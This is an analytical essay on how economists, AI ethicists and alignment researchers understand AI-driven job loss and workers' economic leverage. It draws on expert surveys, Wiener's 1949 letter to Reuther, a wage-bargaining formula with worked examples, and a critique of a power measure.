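# Labor displacement and the loss of human economic leverage: a shared concern of economists, AI ethicists and alignment researchers

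## Three groups of researchers and the question between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the paid work that people do, and researchers in at least three fields study how this affects workers. Economists study who loses work or wages when machines take over a task, and who gets the money instead. AI ethicists, who study the harms AI systems cause in use, look at how companies treat the workers who label data for these systems or follow their instructions. Some alignment researchers, who mainly work on getting AI to do what people want, argue that people could lose their influence over firms and governments, as well as their jobs, if no employer needs their work.

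Members of all three groups would agree that AI threatens workers, but they may not mean the same thing by it. Any difference matters because a remedy for one threat may do nothing about another.

### Four terms

Labor displacement happens when machines or software take over tasks or jobs that people used to do. If a supermarket installs self-service tills and needs one attendant instead of six cashiers, it has displaced five workers. Those five may find other work, at better or worse pay, so displacement is not the same as unemployment.

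The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, as opposed to the part that goes to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines and patents. If a bakery has 100 dollars left after paying for flour and power, and gives 60 to its bakers and 40 to its owner, its labor share is 60 percent. If a new oven raises the 100 dollars to 200 and the bakers now get 80, their pay rises by a third but their share falls to 40 percent. Workers can therefore be better off than before while losing ground relative to owners.

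*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the American labor share at around 60 percent and describes it as remarkably stable for over a century. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) cites research in which earlier waves of technology pushed labor's share down and capital's up. Both can be true, because labor's share can decline for a time while its long-run average stays steady. But whether a reader sees a large fall as a break with history or a continuation of it depends on which of these accounts they start from.

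Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary a good deal. For questions about work, the useful definition is an AI able to do essentially all economically valuable work. Such a system could work as a bookkeeper, a translator and a site manager at the same time, in as many copies as employers wanted.

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. A child who hears "get those toys off the floor" and shoves them under the bed has followed the instruction but not done what the parent wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a related problem in 1949, writing that machines will do what we ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". He wrote this in a newspaper essay that went unpublished until the reporter Markoff printed excerpts about 64 years later. Most alignment researchers apply the word to AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to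 whole societies. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas who are strangers to a coffee drinker supply the coffee mostly out of self-interest, and to that extent the economy is aligned with the drinker.

### Who the groups are and what they claim

Economists have worried about machines for two centuries. David Ricardo, whom Jacobs quotes, thought the substitution of machinery for labor "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". Jobs persisted, and many later social scientists called such fears the "Luddite fallacy", after the English textile workers who smashed machines. Modern research falls somewhere between these positions. In the studies that Jacobs reviews, digital technology raised the wages of people whose skills it complemented, while pay stagnated for many workers in routine, middle-skill jobs and their occupations shrank. Economists often release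 this work as working papers a year or more before it appears in economics journals. Many use models in which a long list of tasks is divided between people and machines.

Economists mainly argue that automation usually raises total output but can leave particular workers poorer and move income from labor to capital. How bad this gets depends on whether new work appears for people as fast as machines take over the old.

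AI ethics is much younger. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formalization of both AI ethics and AI safety to the mid-2010s, when organizations began to adopt AI systems. The ethicists' two main venues, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. Their proceedings cover bias and fairness more than work, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that present and near-term effects on labor conditions feature much more prominently in them than in safety research. The topics include the abuse of crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for piece rates, and software that manages people at work.

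The ethicists' core claim about labor is that AI already harms workers, including those whose labor it depends on. They argue that the harm falls hardest on people with little power to refuse bad terms, and that it occurs even before machines can replace them.

Alignment research usually counts as a branch of AI safety, though *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some people treat it as a separate camp and others place it under ethics. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to their field. They publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to gather papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to get a fair sample. Few safety researchers focus on labor. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most work on catastrophic risk from AI deals with deliberate misuse or with an AI system suddenly seizing power.

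Their core claim is that economies and states serve people tolerably well in part because they cannot run without people's work and cooperation. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens, and people could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power.

Suppose a translation agency switches to AI and one of its translators loses most of her commissions. An economist will ask what she earns a year later and what happened to the agency's profits. An ethicist will ask whether she now corrects machine output at half her old rate, and whether anyone asked her before using her past translations as training data. An alignment researcher will have less to say about her in particular, because the country still depends on human labor as much as it did before she lost work. Alignment researchers worry about nearly everyone ending up in her position.

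The groups also differ in their moral concerns. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that safety researchers frame alignment as a problem of control, while ethicists frame it as one of justice. Kulveit and colleagues fit the description of safety researchers. They say explicitly that they do not mean to argue about whether present societies are ethical or just, only that the mechanisms that keep those societies roughly responsive to people are at risk. Many ethicists consider the justice of present arrangements the main question.

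These communities mostly work separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from ethics and half from safety, and used a language model to score how much each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classified 95.4 percent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 attacked the other side's framing.

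I don't think the large number shows hostility. A paper on the robustness of image classifiers that never mentions ethics counts as disengaged, and most papers in any field ignore most other fields. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. The authors checked a subset by hand, and their agreement with the model became substantial only after they reviewed the disputed cases. The sample includes no economists, so the study doesn't show how much either field reads them.

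### Topic, forecast and mechanism

Researchers who work separately may still agree, but this can mean that they name the same topic, make the same forecast, or accept the same mechanism. These kinds of agreement are easy to confuse.

Two doctors are worried about a patient's fever, and both expect it to pass 40 degrees by midnight. They share a topic and a forecast. But one thinks the cause is a bacterial infection and the other thinks it is a virus, so they disagree about the mechanism. That disagreement may not show until someone has to choose a treatment.

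People discussing AI and jobs can misunderstand each other from the start. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal added, but Altman had meant extinction. The blogger jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, recalls that people all over Twitter mocked the remark, but partly defends it on the grounds that if AI took over nearly all work, people might end up with too little power to secure the resources they live on. That argument would connect the two fears, but Blumenthal had not made it.

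A causal model describes what causes what, precisely enough to predict the effect of an intervention. A forecast can be accurate without one. A thermometer reading is a decent guide to how ill a patient will feel tonight, but cooling the thermometer won't make the patient better. Someone with a causal model of the illness can say which actions will help the patient and which will only change the reading.

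This suggests testing whether the three groups' accounts predict the same result from the same intervention. If the patient is given an antibiotic, the doctor who suspects bacteria expects the fever to break and the doctor who suspects a virus expects no change, so their earlier agreement about midnight settled very little.

An intervention can test two accounts against each other only if they could predict different results from it. Paracetamol brings a fever down whatever the infection, so both doctors would predict the same result and learn nothing about who is right. The two sides must also be predicting the same outcome. If an economist forecasts national income and an ethicist forecasts the pay of content moderators, their numbers can differ even if they agree about causes. A patient can also have two infections at once, so a real difference in predictions doesn't necessarily make one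 side wrong about everything.

If a government paid every adult enough to live on, anyone who thinks the harm of displacement is lost earnings should expect most of that harm to go away. Those who think the harm is lost economic leverage, meaning the power to get better terms by withholding something the other side needs, should expect much of it to remain, because the recipients would still have nothing to withhold. jesswhittles makes this distinction between ensuring that people without jobs have money and ensuring that they have power.

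Jacobs adds another loss, that of the job itself, which falls on neither side of the question. In his survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, a fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered up to 120 percent of their salary to leave it. The offer was hypothetical, and people may behave differently if the money were real. Still, the answers suggest that some workers would consider themselves worse off on a full replacement income, for reasons that have little to do with bargaining.

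### Wiener's letter to Reuther

The idea that displacement weakens workers' bargaining power is older than any of these research communities. Norbert Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers, on August 13, 1949. According to the historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production*, General Electric had approached Wiener twice that spring about industrial controls, and he had turned the company down. The letter, available in full online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), describes a cheap computer that takes readings from photocells and thermometers and drives the shafts of other machines. Wiener wrote that it would lead to "the factory without employees", and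 he guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or much sooner in a war. He also wrote that labor that competes with slaves, human or mechanical, "must accept the conditions of work of slave labor". He suggested that the union might produce such machines itself and secure the profits for an organization that served labor, but he also offered to support Reuther if Reuther preferred to suppress the idea altogether.

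Reuther came to share at least the worry about jobs. A few years later, as head of the CIO, a federation of industrial unions, he warned a congressional committee about automation. Time's *AUTOMATION* reports his example of an engine-block line where 41 workers did work that had once taken 117.

Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment was wrong. Twenty years after the letter, fewer than 4% of American workers were unemployed. His point about bargaining held up better, at least in oil refining. According to Noble, American refineries employed 112,500 production workers in 1957 and 81,900 in 1964, as computer control spread. Those who stayed could no longer shut down a plant by striking. When the oil workers' union struck against Shell in August 1962, the company's Houston refinery kept running at nearly full capacity, and the union had to accept the displacement of 433 men.

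Refineries are a favorable case for this mechanism because their production is continuous and a few supervisors can keep a highly automated plant running. That would not have worked in a strike at a 1962 car plant. But the episode shows that workers can be displaced and lose leverage at the same time in an economy with plenty of jobs, which a forecaster who watched only the unemployment rate would have missed. Noble reports that by 1964 a trade journal was noting with some concern that the union had begun to look for political weapons to replace the strike.

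## What expert surveys show about agreement

Most expert surveys record what respondents expect or how worried they are, and few record their reasons. Two large surveys on AI, work and inequality were published in 2026. In one, specialists in AI risk rated 24 dangers. In the other, economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public gave numerical forecasts for the American economy. Many respondents in both think AI could make society much more unequal. They agree on a topic and, to some extent, on a forecast, but this doesn't show whether they have the same mechanism in mind.

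### The Delphi study

A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously over several rounds, letting them see each other's answers and reasons and revise their own. This clears up disagreements that come from misread questions, and anonymity removes the pressure to side with the most senior experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds.

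The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue that had sorted 1,725 risks into groups. Panelists rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For each, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level was by 2030. Someone who put 50 points on level 3, 30 on level 4 and 20 on level 5 would have given an average severity of 3.7 and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Panelists did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organizations take no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to deal with them.

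Power centralization, in which AI gathers power and resources in a few hands, had an average severity of 3.47, just below the three risks that tied for first at 3.49. Panelists gave it an 18 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 11 percent with mitigations. On a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and could name the three that worried them most. Power centralization came second at 23.5 percent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent.

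The risk of inequality and unemployment was not among the five rated most severe, but it was one of only five whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 percent with mitigations, at 11 percent. Panelists were less worried about what the study calls the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Its average severity was at most 3.44, and they put its chance of catastrophe with mitigations between 5 and 10 percent.

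All of these probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

### One worry in several categories

Someone who fears that AI will take people's work could have recorded that fear under any of the three headings. The definitions overlap, and rising inequality appears in two of them. The inequality and unemployment category also combines job automation, studied mostly by economists, with worse jobs and "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers", studied mostly by ethicists. An economist thinking of call centers and an ethicist thinking of underpaid data labelers could give this category the same rating for unrelated reasons.

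The question about top concerns can also make worry about displacement look less common than it is, because it splits that worry across three headings. Three experts who all feared the effects of displacement might each have chosen a different one. The published percentages can't simply be added up, because an expert who chose all three would be counted three times.

Panelists gave very different reasons in their written comments. Saeri and colleagues published up to five representative comments for each risk. Under power centralization, one panelist cited the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, which by then made up 38 percent of the index. Another expected big AI companies to squeeze out startups, and a third worried that poorer countries would lack computing resources. A fourth thought rich AI companies might buy up land and housing, and a fifth imagined them selling personal data to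 governments for surveillance. None of the five mentioned workers losing the power to withhold their labor.

Under the heading of devaluation of human effort, one panelist expected mass displacement to cut tax receipts, leave governments with huge deficits and lead to civil unrest. Another counted deaths in self-driving car crashes, reasoning that these cars devalue the driver's attention. Both harms involve human effort in some sense, but a policy that prevented one would do nothing about the other.

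One panelist used the phrase "gradual disempowerment" to justify a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5 percent with mitigations. This seems to be the closest of the printed comments to what the alignment researchers argue, but it appears under a fourth heading, loss of human agency and autonomy, so anyone who looked only at the three economic categories would miss it.

Saeri and colleagues connect some of these concerns in their own discussion, citing Kulveit and colleagues' argument that economies and states spread power partly because they need people. On a web page about the findings, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team also lists the substitution of human labor as one possible reason some risks persist despite mitigations, and suggests labor protections as part of the response. This is the researchers' interpretation, which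 the panel was never asked to rate.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, each with its own threshold for catastrophe. The thresholds included more than a million deaths, financial losses of 100 billion dollars, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told panelists to go by the most severe harm if several were possible, so financial losses alone could be enough for a catastrophic rating.

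One panelist called the question about inequality and unemployment "severely flawed" and gave two examples. If AI put 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 out of work for a year, they would lose $10 million in total, which already counts as "substantial" harm on the scale. If one million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic. The panelist noted that this could happen even in "benign or flourishing paths for the future". The engineers might all have good new jobs by the second year, while everyone else enjoyed cheaper software.

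Two panelists could each put 11 points on "catastrophic", and the average would show perfect agreement, even if one expected engineers to lose a hundred billion dollars and the other expected a dictatorship that no one can remove. The engineers' loss would be painful, but it equals about a third of one percent of what the United States produces in a year. A year of generous unemployment pay would largely make up for it but would do nothing about the dictatorship.

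Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined a different "causal pathway" to the same threshold, and that the thresholds may not be equally bad, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also deliberately kept the description of mitigations brief, so each panelist may have pictured different policies. A test of causal models needs predictions about particular interventions, but the fall from 18 to 11 percent for power centralization is only a sign of general faith in policy.

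The five-year horizon also makes low ratings harder to interpret. An expert could accept every step of the argument about gradual loss of influence and still give it a low rating because the worst of it would come after 2030.

The published demographics also don't show whether economists, ethicists and alignment researchers gave different answers, because they break the panel down by region, gender, type of organization and area of expertise, but not by discipline. An economist and a computer scientist at the same university are counted under the same type of organization. Area of expertise is a poor substitute for discipline, because the average panelist claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. The 66 panelists who claimed expertise in inequality and unemployment could be mostly labor economists or include hardly any.

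### Who should answer for lost jobs

Panelists also rated how responsible various parties were for dealing with each risk. On nearly all 24 risks, they considered developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible, along with governments and regulators. At least one panelist disagreed that developers should have to deal with lost jobs, arguing that makers of solar cells don't have to answer for lost coal mining jobs and that mine owners, unions or governments should take care of the miners. By the same logic, chatbot makers owe nothing to call center workers, whose employers should protect or retrain them when adopting chatbots.

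Another panelist, who worked at an AI startup, blamed the cloud companies that rent out computing power. The startup had struggled to get dedicated chips because the main providers favored their existing corporate clients. The panelist thought many of those clients were driving the rise in inequality and the decline in job quality, while small firms that wanted to use AI for good had to pay more.

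Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle. That seems right for the question of whether a chatbot maker owes call center workers anything, but these two panelists also seem to disagree about facts. If a government made cloud companies reserve chips for small firms, the startup employee would presumably expect inequality to ease. The other panelist would have little reason to expect any change for call center workers, because their employers could still buy chatbots.

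### What economists and AI experts forecast

A second survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), does separate economists from other experts. It covers 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. It took respondents eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it, even at 100 dollars an hour. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those they had invited, but had too few AI experts to do the same for them.

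Respondents first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day programming jobs and run semi-autonomous laboratories. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability, but the scenarios did not specify how widely people would use it.

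The economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance on average, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. AI experts gave the two faster scenarios a combined 62 percent, compared with the economists' 61. Everyone then forecast a range of economic measures, overall and assuming a given scenario came true. The economists and AI experts differed in their median forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress.

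| Measure | Starting point | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% (2025) | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% (2025) | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | about 4% (2025) | 6% | 8% |
| Labor share | 55.5% (2025) | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% (2023) | 80% | 80% |

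The two groups agree on the direction of every change. The AI experts expect considerably more growth than the economists do, but a lower labor share and a lower income for the typical household. They seem to think that AI will produce more and that its owners will keep more of the proceeds. Both groups expect the typical household to be better off than in 2023, after inflation.

Labor force participation is the proportion of adults who have a job or are looking for one. People who stop looking lower this rate but are not counted as unemployed, so economists can expect participation to fall by more than seven points while unemployment stays at only 6 percent. AI would account for only part of the fall. Economists expect participation to drop to 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow, largely because the population is aging. The remaining 4.2 points equal about 11 million people, which Karger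 and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

If the wealth forecast is right, wealth in the United States will be more concentrated than at any time since the late 1930s. In general, the economists expect large changes that have precedents. Without assuming any scenario, they forecast that labor force participation will be 58.3 percent in 2050 and that the richest tenth of households will hold 75 percent of the wealth. Superforecasters expect the same 75 percent even after rapid progress, a much smaller rise than either group of experts expects.

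### Disagreement within one profession

The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. The typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that labor force participation in 2050 would be between 45.5 and 61 percent if AI progressed rapidly. A rate of 61 percent would be an ordinary decline, while 45.5 percent would mean that tens of millions of people had left the labor force.

Karger and colleagues examined whether experts disagree mainly about how good AI will get or about what capable AI does to an economy. They used a standard statistical method that splits the total spread in forecasts into parts. For participation in 2050, about 60 percent of the spread came from individual economists being unsure of their own forecasts, 39.7 percent from economists disagreeing about what would happen within a given scenario, and 0.2 percent from disagreement about which scenario would come true.

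The scenarios are broad, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. Two economists could both assume rapid progress while one imagines excellent robots and the other imagines clumsy ones. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because most respondents whose written reasons departed from the scenarios expected the same thing, faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Even if they have somewhat underestimated the effect, it is probably too small to explain the gap between 39.7 and 0.2.

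So the economists don't share one causal model. Despite having the same training and assuming the same technology, they disagree about how fast firms will adopt it and whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. The differences between economists, AI experts and the other groups were small compared with the differences within each group. Knowing that a forecast came from an economist therefore reveals less about it than phrases like "what economists think" imply.

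Many other surveys cover only one field. Karger and colleagues mention a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, and a poll of leading economists on whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment within ten years. The questions differ too much to compare the answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more useful for comparing fields because it puts the same monthly questions to computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. In February 2026, its members thought rapid progress more likely than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. That fits the finding that experts' views about how fast AI will progress do little to determine their views about its effects.

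None of these surveys has a separate category for AI ethicists or alignment researchers. The 52 AI experts in Karger's survey were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers at think tanks and similar institutions. They may include some alignment researchers, but their median answers can't represent that field's view.

### Support for policies

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies, which brings their survey closer than the Delphi study to a test of causal models. Respondents predicted what each would do to growth and participation, and said whether they wanted it. Four of the six bear most directly on displaced workers or on who gets the money from AI:

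- Retraining would give displaced workers up to 25,000 dollars a year for two years.
- A universal basic income would pay every adult 1,000 dollars a month, funded by a 15 percent sales tax of the kind known as VAT.
- A job guarantee would offer anyone who wanted it a federal job at 15 dollars an hour or more.
- A compute tax would charge heavy users of electricity for AI and pass the money on to consumers.

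| Share in favor | Economists | AI experts | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| Compute tax | 30.5% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 57.1% |

Economists and AI experts hardly differ on retraining or basic income. They differ most on the job guarantee, which AI experts were two and a half times as likely as economists to support, though only about 18 AI experts favored it. Many economists were firmly against it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, reports that 56.8 percent of economists opposed the job guarantee, 45.9 percent the compute tax and 38.2 percent the basic income.

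These preferences don't follow from the forecasts. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation by one or two points by 2030, more than any other policy listed, yet they liked it least. The public's forecasts for growth and participation differed only modestly from the economists', but members of the public were about four times as likely to want guaranteed jobs. People who agree about what a policy would do can still disagree about whether it is worth having, so a difference in support is weak evidence that two groups disagree about a policy's effects.

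The answers also depend on how fast respondents expected progress to be. The question about support was not conditional on rapid progress, which most economists considered unlikely. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable if progress were rapid. A vote against it in 2026 may therefore be weak evidence of what the same person would favor in an economy that needed far fewer workers.

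Economists expected a basic income to lower labor force participation by two percentage points and leave growth unchanged. Some objected that people would work less, though that may be a benefit if the aim is to free them from bad jobs. A worker who can live on 1,000 dollars a month can more easily turn down a poor offer, but strikes may have less force in a country where fewer people work. The survey measured neither effect because it covered only each policy's effects on growth and participation.

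## What economic leverage is and how it differs from income

When a basic income affects job offers and strikes, it is affecting economic leverage. People can lose this leverage without a drop in pay, and even rich people can lack it.

### Withholding something the other side needs

Economic leverage is the power to get better terms from a firm, market or state because you can withhold something it needs. Its strength depends on how much the other side would lose even after making its best alternative arrangement, and on how much you would lose. The sociologist Richard Emerson traced power to this kind of unequal dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations*. If a cook needs the job more than the restaurant needs that cook, the restaurant has more leverage.

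Workers have leverage over an employer because they can quit or strike. Buyers have leverage over a market because they can spend their money elsewhere or keep it. Citizens have leverage over a state because they can refuse to pay taxes, serve in the army or comply with orders, though usually at the risk of punishment. A person can have one of these kinds of leverage without the others.

Income is what someone receives, and leverage is only one possible reason for receiving it. Wealth can add to leverage, because a striker with savings can hold out longer and an investor can refuse to lend. Employment doesn't guarantee leverage, and a sought-after engineer has plenty of it even between jobs. Votes count equally whether or not anyone needs the voter, so a country's pensioners can win an election even if they can't stop production at any factory. They could then protect the right to strike,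 which would give other people leverage.

Workers' leverage as customers does less to stop firms from impoverishing them than people sometimes argue. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm loses only a fraction of the demand that its own automation destroys. Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same workers, and one cuts its wage bill by $1,000. If the workers would have spent all of that money evenly across the ten firms, the firm saves $1,000 and loses $100 in sales. If all ten firms do this, they may all end up worse off, but none has a reason to stop on its own.

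### A formula for wages

A simple bargaining formula shows how a replacement affects pay:

w = b + β(c − b)

Here w is the wage and b is the worker's outside option, meaning what she would get if she left, such as pay from another job or unemployment benefits. The cost of the employer's best replacement, whether a person, a machine or an AI, is c, which includes training, delays and mistakes. The formula caps c at the value of the worker's output, because an employer would leave a job undone rather than pay more than it is worth.

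The worker won't accept less than b and the employer won't pay more than c, so they have c − b to divide. Her bargaining share, β, is the fraction that goes to her, between 0 and 1, and it reflects things like union strength and how long each side can wait. Economists get this split from Nash bargaining, a standard theory in which the two sides settle on the wage w that maximizes (w − b)^β × (c − w)^(1−β), a weighted product of their gains.

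Suppose a worker produces 100 dollars' worth of output a day, could earn 40 elsewhere, and has a bargaining share of 0.5. If nobody else can do the job, the most her employer would pay her (c) is 100, and she earns 70. If an AI can do the job for 60, her wage falls to 50. If the AI's price drops to 40, so does her wage. The table also includes a worker whose strong union has raised her bargaining share to 0.9.

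| Cost of the best replacement | Wage if β = 0.5 | Wage if β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no substitute) | 70 | 94 |
| 60 | 50 | 58 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

The employer hasn't dismissed anyone in any of these cases, and may not have bought the AI. When the AI costs 60 dollars a day, the employer keeps the worker at a wage of 50 and makes 20 dollars a day more than before. The two sides can still agree on a wage until the AI costs less than 40. By then the worker's income has fallen by 43 percent, but the amount she could get because this employer needed her has fallen from 30 dollars to zero.

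*The AI Layoff Trap* describes the same thing on a larger scale. As wages approach the cost of AI, firms save less by automating, so they displace fewer people. But the workers who keep their jobs then earn little more than it would cost to replace them with AI, and their buying power collapses even though there are few layoffs.

The wage cannot exceed c, whatever the bargaining share. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches the same limit without bargaining. In its model of competitive markets, workers who are perfect substitutes for AI earn a wage equal to the price of AI.

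The example also assumes the worker's outside option stays at 40, which is probably too optimistic if AI spreads widely, because the other employer who would have paid 40 can buy the same AI. If that employer stops hiring and the worker's next best option is 20 in benefits, then with an AI at 40 she earns 30. In one scenario in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), large AI firms undercut human employers until those employers disappear, and wages fall to what people could get outside the market. Even a small employer can keep wages up by giving workers somewhere else to go, so its closure can lower wages more than its share of output would suggest.

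AI can also raise pay. If it helps a worker produce 140 dollars' worth a day instead of 100, and still can't do the job without her, the formula gives her 90 instead of 70. Some workers seem to have noticed this: in the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 14 percent of those who saw the largest productivity gains said they had become more likely to ask for a raise since AI came to their industry. But that group was only 6 percent of the sample, so the workers in it who said this were less than 1 percent of the sample.

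Some direct evidence suggests that the threat of automation alone can lower wages. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined American wage data with an index of how easily machines could take over each occupation. Workers in the more automatable occupations earned less even where employers had not adopted the technology, and experience raised their pay by less. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. The table has the same pattern. When a substitute appears at 60, the worker with the strong union loses 36 dollars and the other loses 20, but the union member started with higher pay and still ends up better paid. Arnoud's evidence is suggestive at best, since automatable occupations may pay less for other reasons.

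### Hard cases

A retiree with ten million dollars in index funds has a high income and almost no leverage. She has no job to quit, and if she sold all her shares, other investors would buy them at about the same price. She would have leverage if she owned the only warehouse next to a factory, because the factory's owner couldn't easily replace it.

A port crane operator has far less money but can be much harder to do without. If all the operators at a port strike, ships wait while the port looks for trained people willing to cross a picket line. An operator who quits alone has much less leverage, because the port has only one vacancy to fill. If the port bought automated cranes, or even threatened to, the whole group would lose leverage.

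Another worker, a clerk, earns 70 dollars a day for work that software could do for 40. Her boss either hasn't looked into the software or likes her too much to use it. In a wage survey she would look just like the worker with no substitute. But if she asked for 75 and her boss checked the price of the software, she could lose the job or much of her pay. Her income depends on her boss's ignorance or kindness, and she has little control over either.

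Annotators label the data that companies use to train AI systems. A company may be unable to build its product without annotation, yet able to replace any one annotator within an hour. For that annotator, c is the pay of the next person in line plus an hour's delay, which may be hardly more than b. Leverage depends on whether the employer needs this particular worker, or this group of workers acting together, and an employer can need the work without needing either.

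Workers find it hard to act together when each can gain by selling the data from her own work. *Labor as Capital* models workers who withhold what they know because they fear AI will take it over. Many workers in its experiment wanted each person to own the data from their own work. In the model, individual ownership can hurt workers because one who sells her data makes her colleagues easier to replace and has no reason to include their loss in her price. Collective ownership solves this problem because the group would consider everyone's bargaining position before selling.

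A citizen might instead live on a state payment of 1,000 dollars a month. If she could also work, the payment could get her a better wage, because she could live on it while turning down low offers. If no employer wants her, she can still choose between shops, which gives each shop a reason to treat her well. But if the state funds her payment by taxing those shops, together they pay 1,000 dollars in tax and get it back only by handing over goods, so they would be better off if the payment and the tax ended. Her spending gives her leverage over any one shop, but it gives the shops as a group no reason to defend her income. To keep that income, she has to rely on her vote, the law and other people's goodwill.

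### Measuring power by share of labor income

Economists might prefer a number to a set of cases. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as the fraction of all labor income that goes to people:

P = (human wage × human labor) / (human wage × human labor + AGI wage × AGI labor)

The "AGI wage" is what an hour of an AGI's work earns for its owner. P is 1 in an economy without AGI and 0 when AGI does everything. Stiefenhofer assumes that human wages decline exponentially as AGI takes over more of the work, and concludes that human economic power collapses with them.

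P rises as AGI gets cheaper, which is the wrong direction for a measure of human power. Stiefenhofer expects the AGI wage to approach zero, which would shrink the denominator. Suppose AGI does 90 percent of the work and the decay constant in Stiefenhofer's wage equation is 5. The human wage has then fallen to about 1 percent of its original level. If the AGI wage levels off at the original human wage, P is about 0.1 percent. If it levels off at a ten-thousandth of that, P is 93 percent, near its maximum, even though people do a tenth of the work for about a hundredth of their old wage and their replacement costs almost nothing.

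P also leaves out income from capital, so it would be zero both in a country where everyone owned an equal share of the AGI and in one where a single family owned it all. It omits outside options and the vote, and it can't distinguish crane operators from annotators if the two groups earn the same total. Other measures based on shares have a related problem. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that, in competitive economies, automation can lower labor's share of income while raising wages.

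### The case against blaming technology

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors stronger unions, argue that the root cause of weak American wages is employers' power rather than technology. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they argue that decades of policy have increased this power. They blame the decline of unions, a minimum wage that Congress left unchanged for long periods, and unemployment that policymakers allowed to stay too high.

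In a perfectly competitive labor market, an employer who underpaid would lose its workers at once, so a large change in wages must come from a change in supply or demand, and technology is an obvious possible cause. In practice, changing jobs can mean a new commute, different child care and new health insurance, so employers can pay somewhat less than workers are worth without losing many of them. Wages can then vary within a range without changing the level of employment, and institutions help determine where in that range pay ends up.

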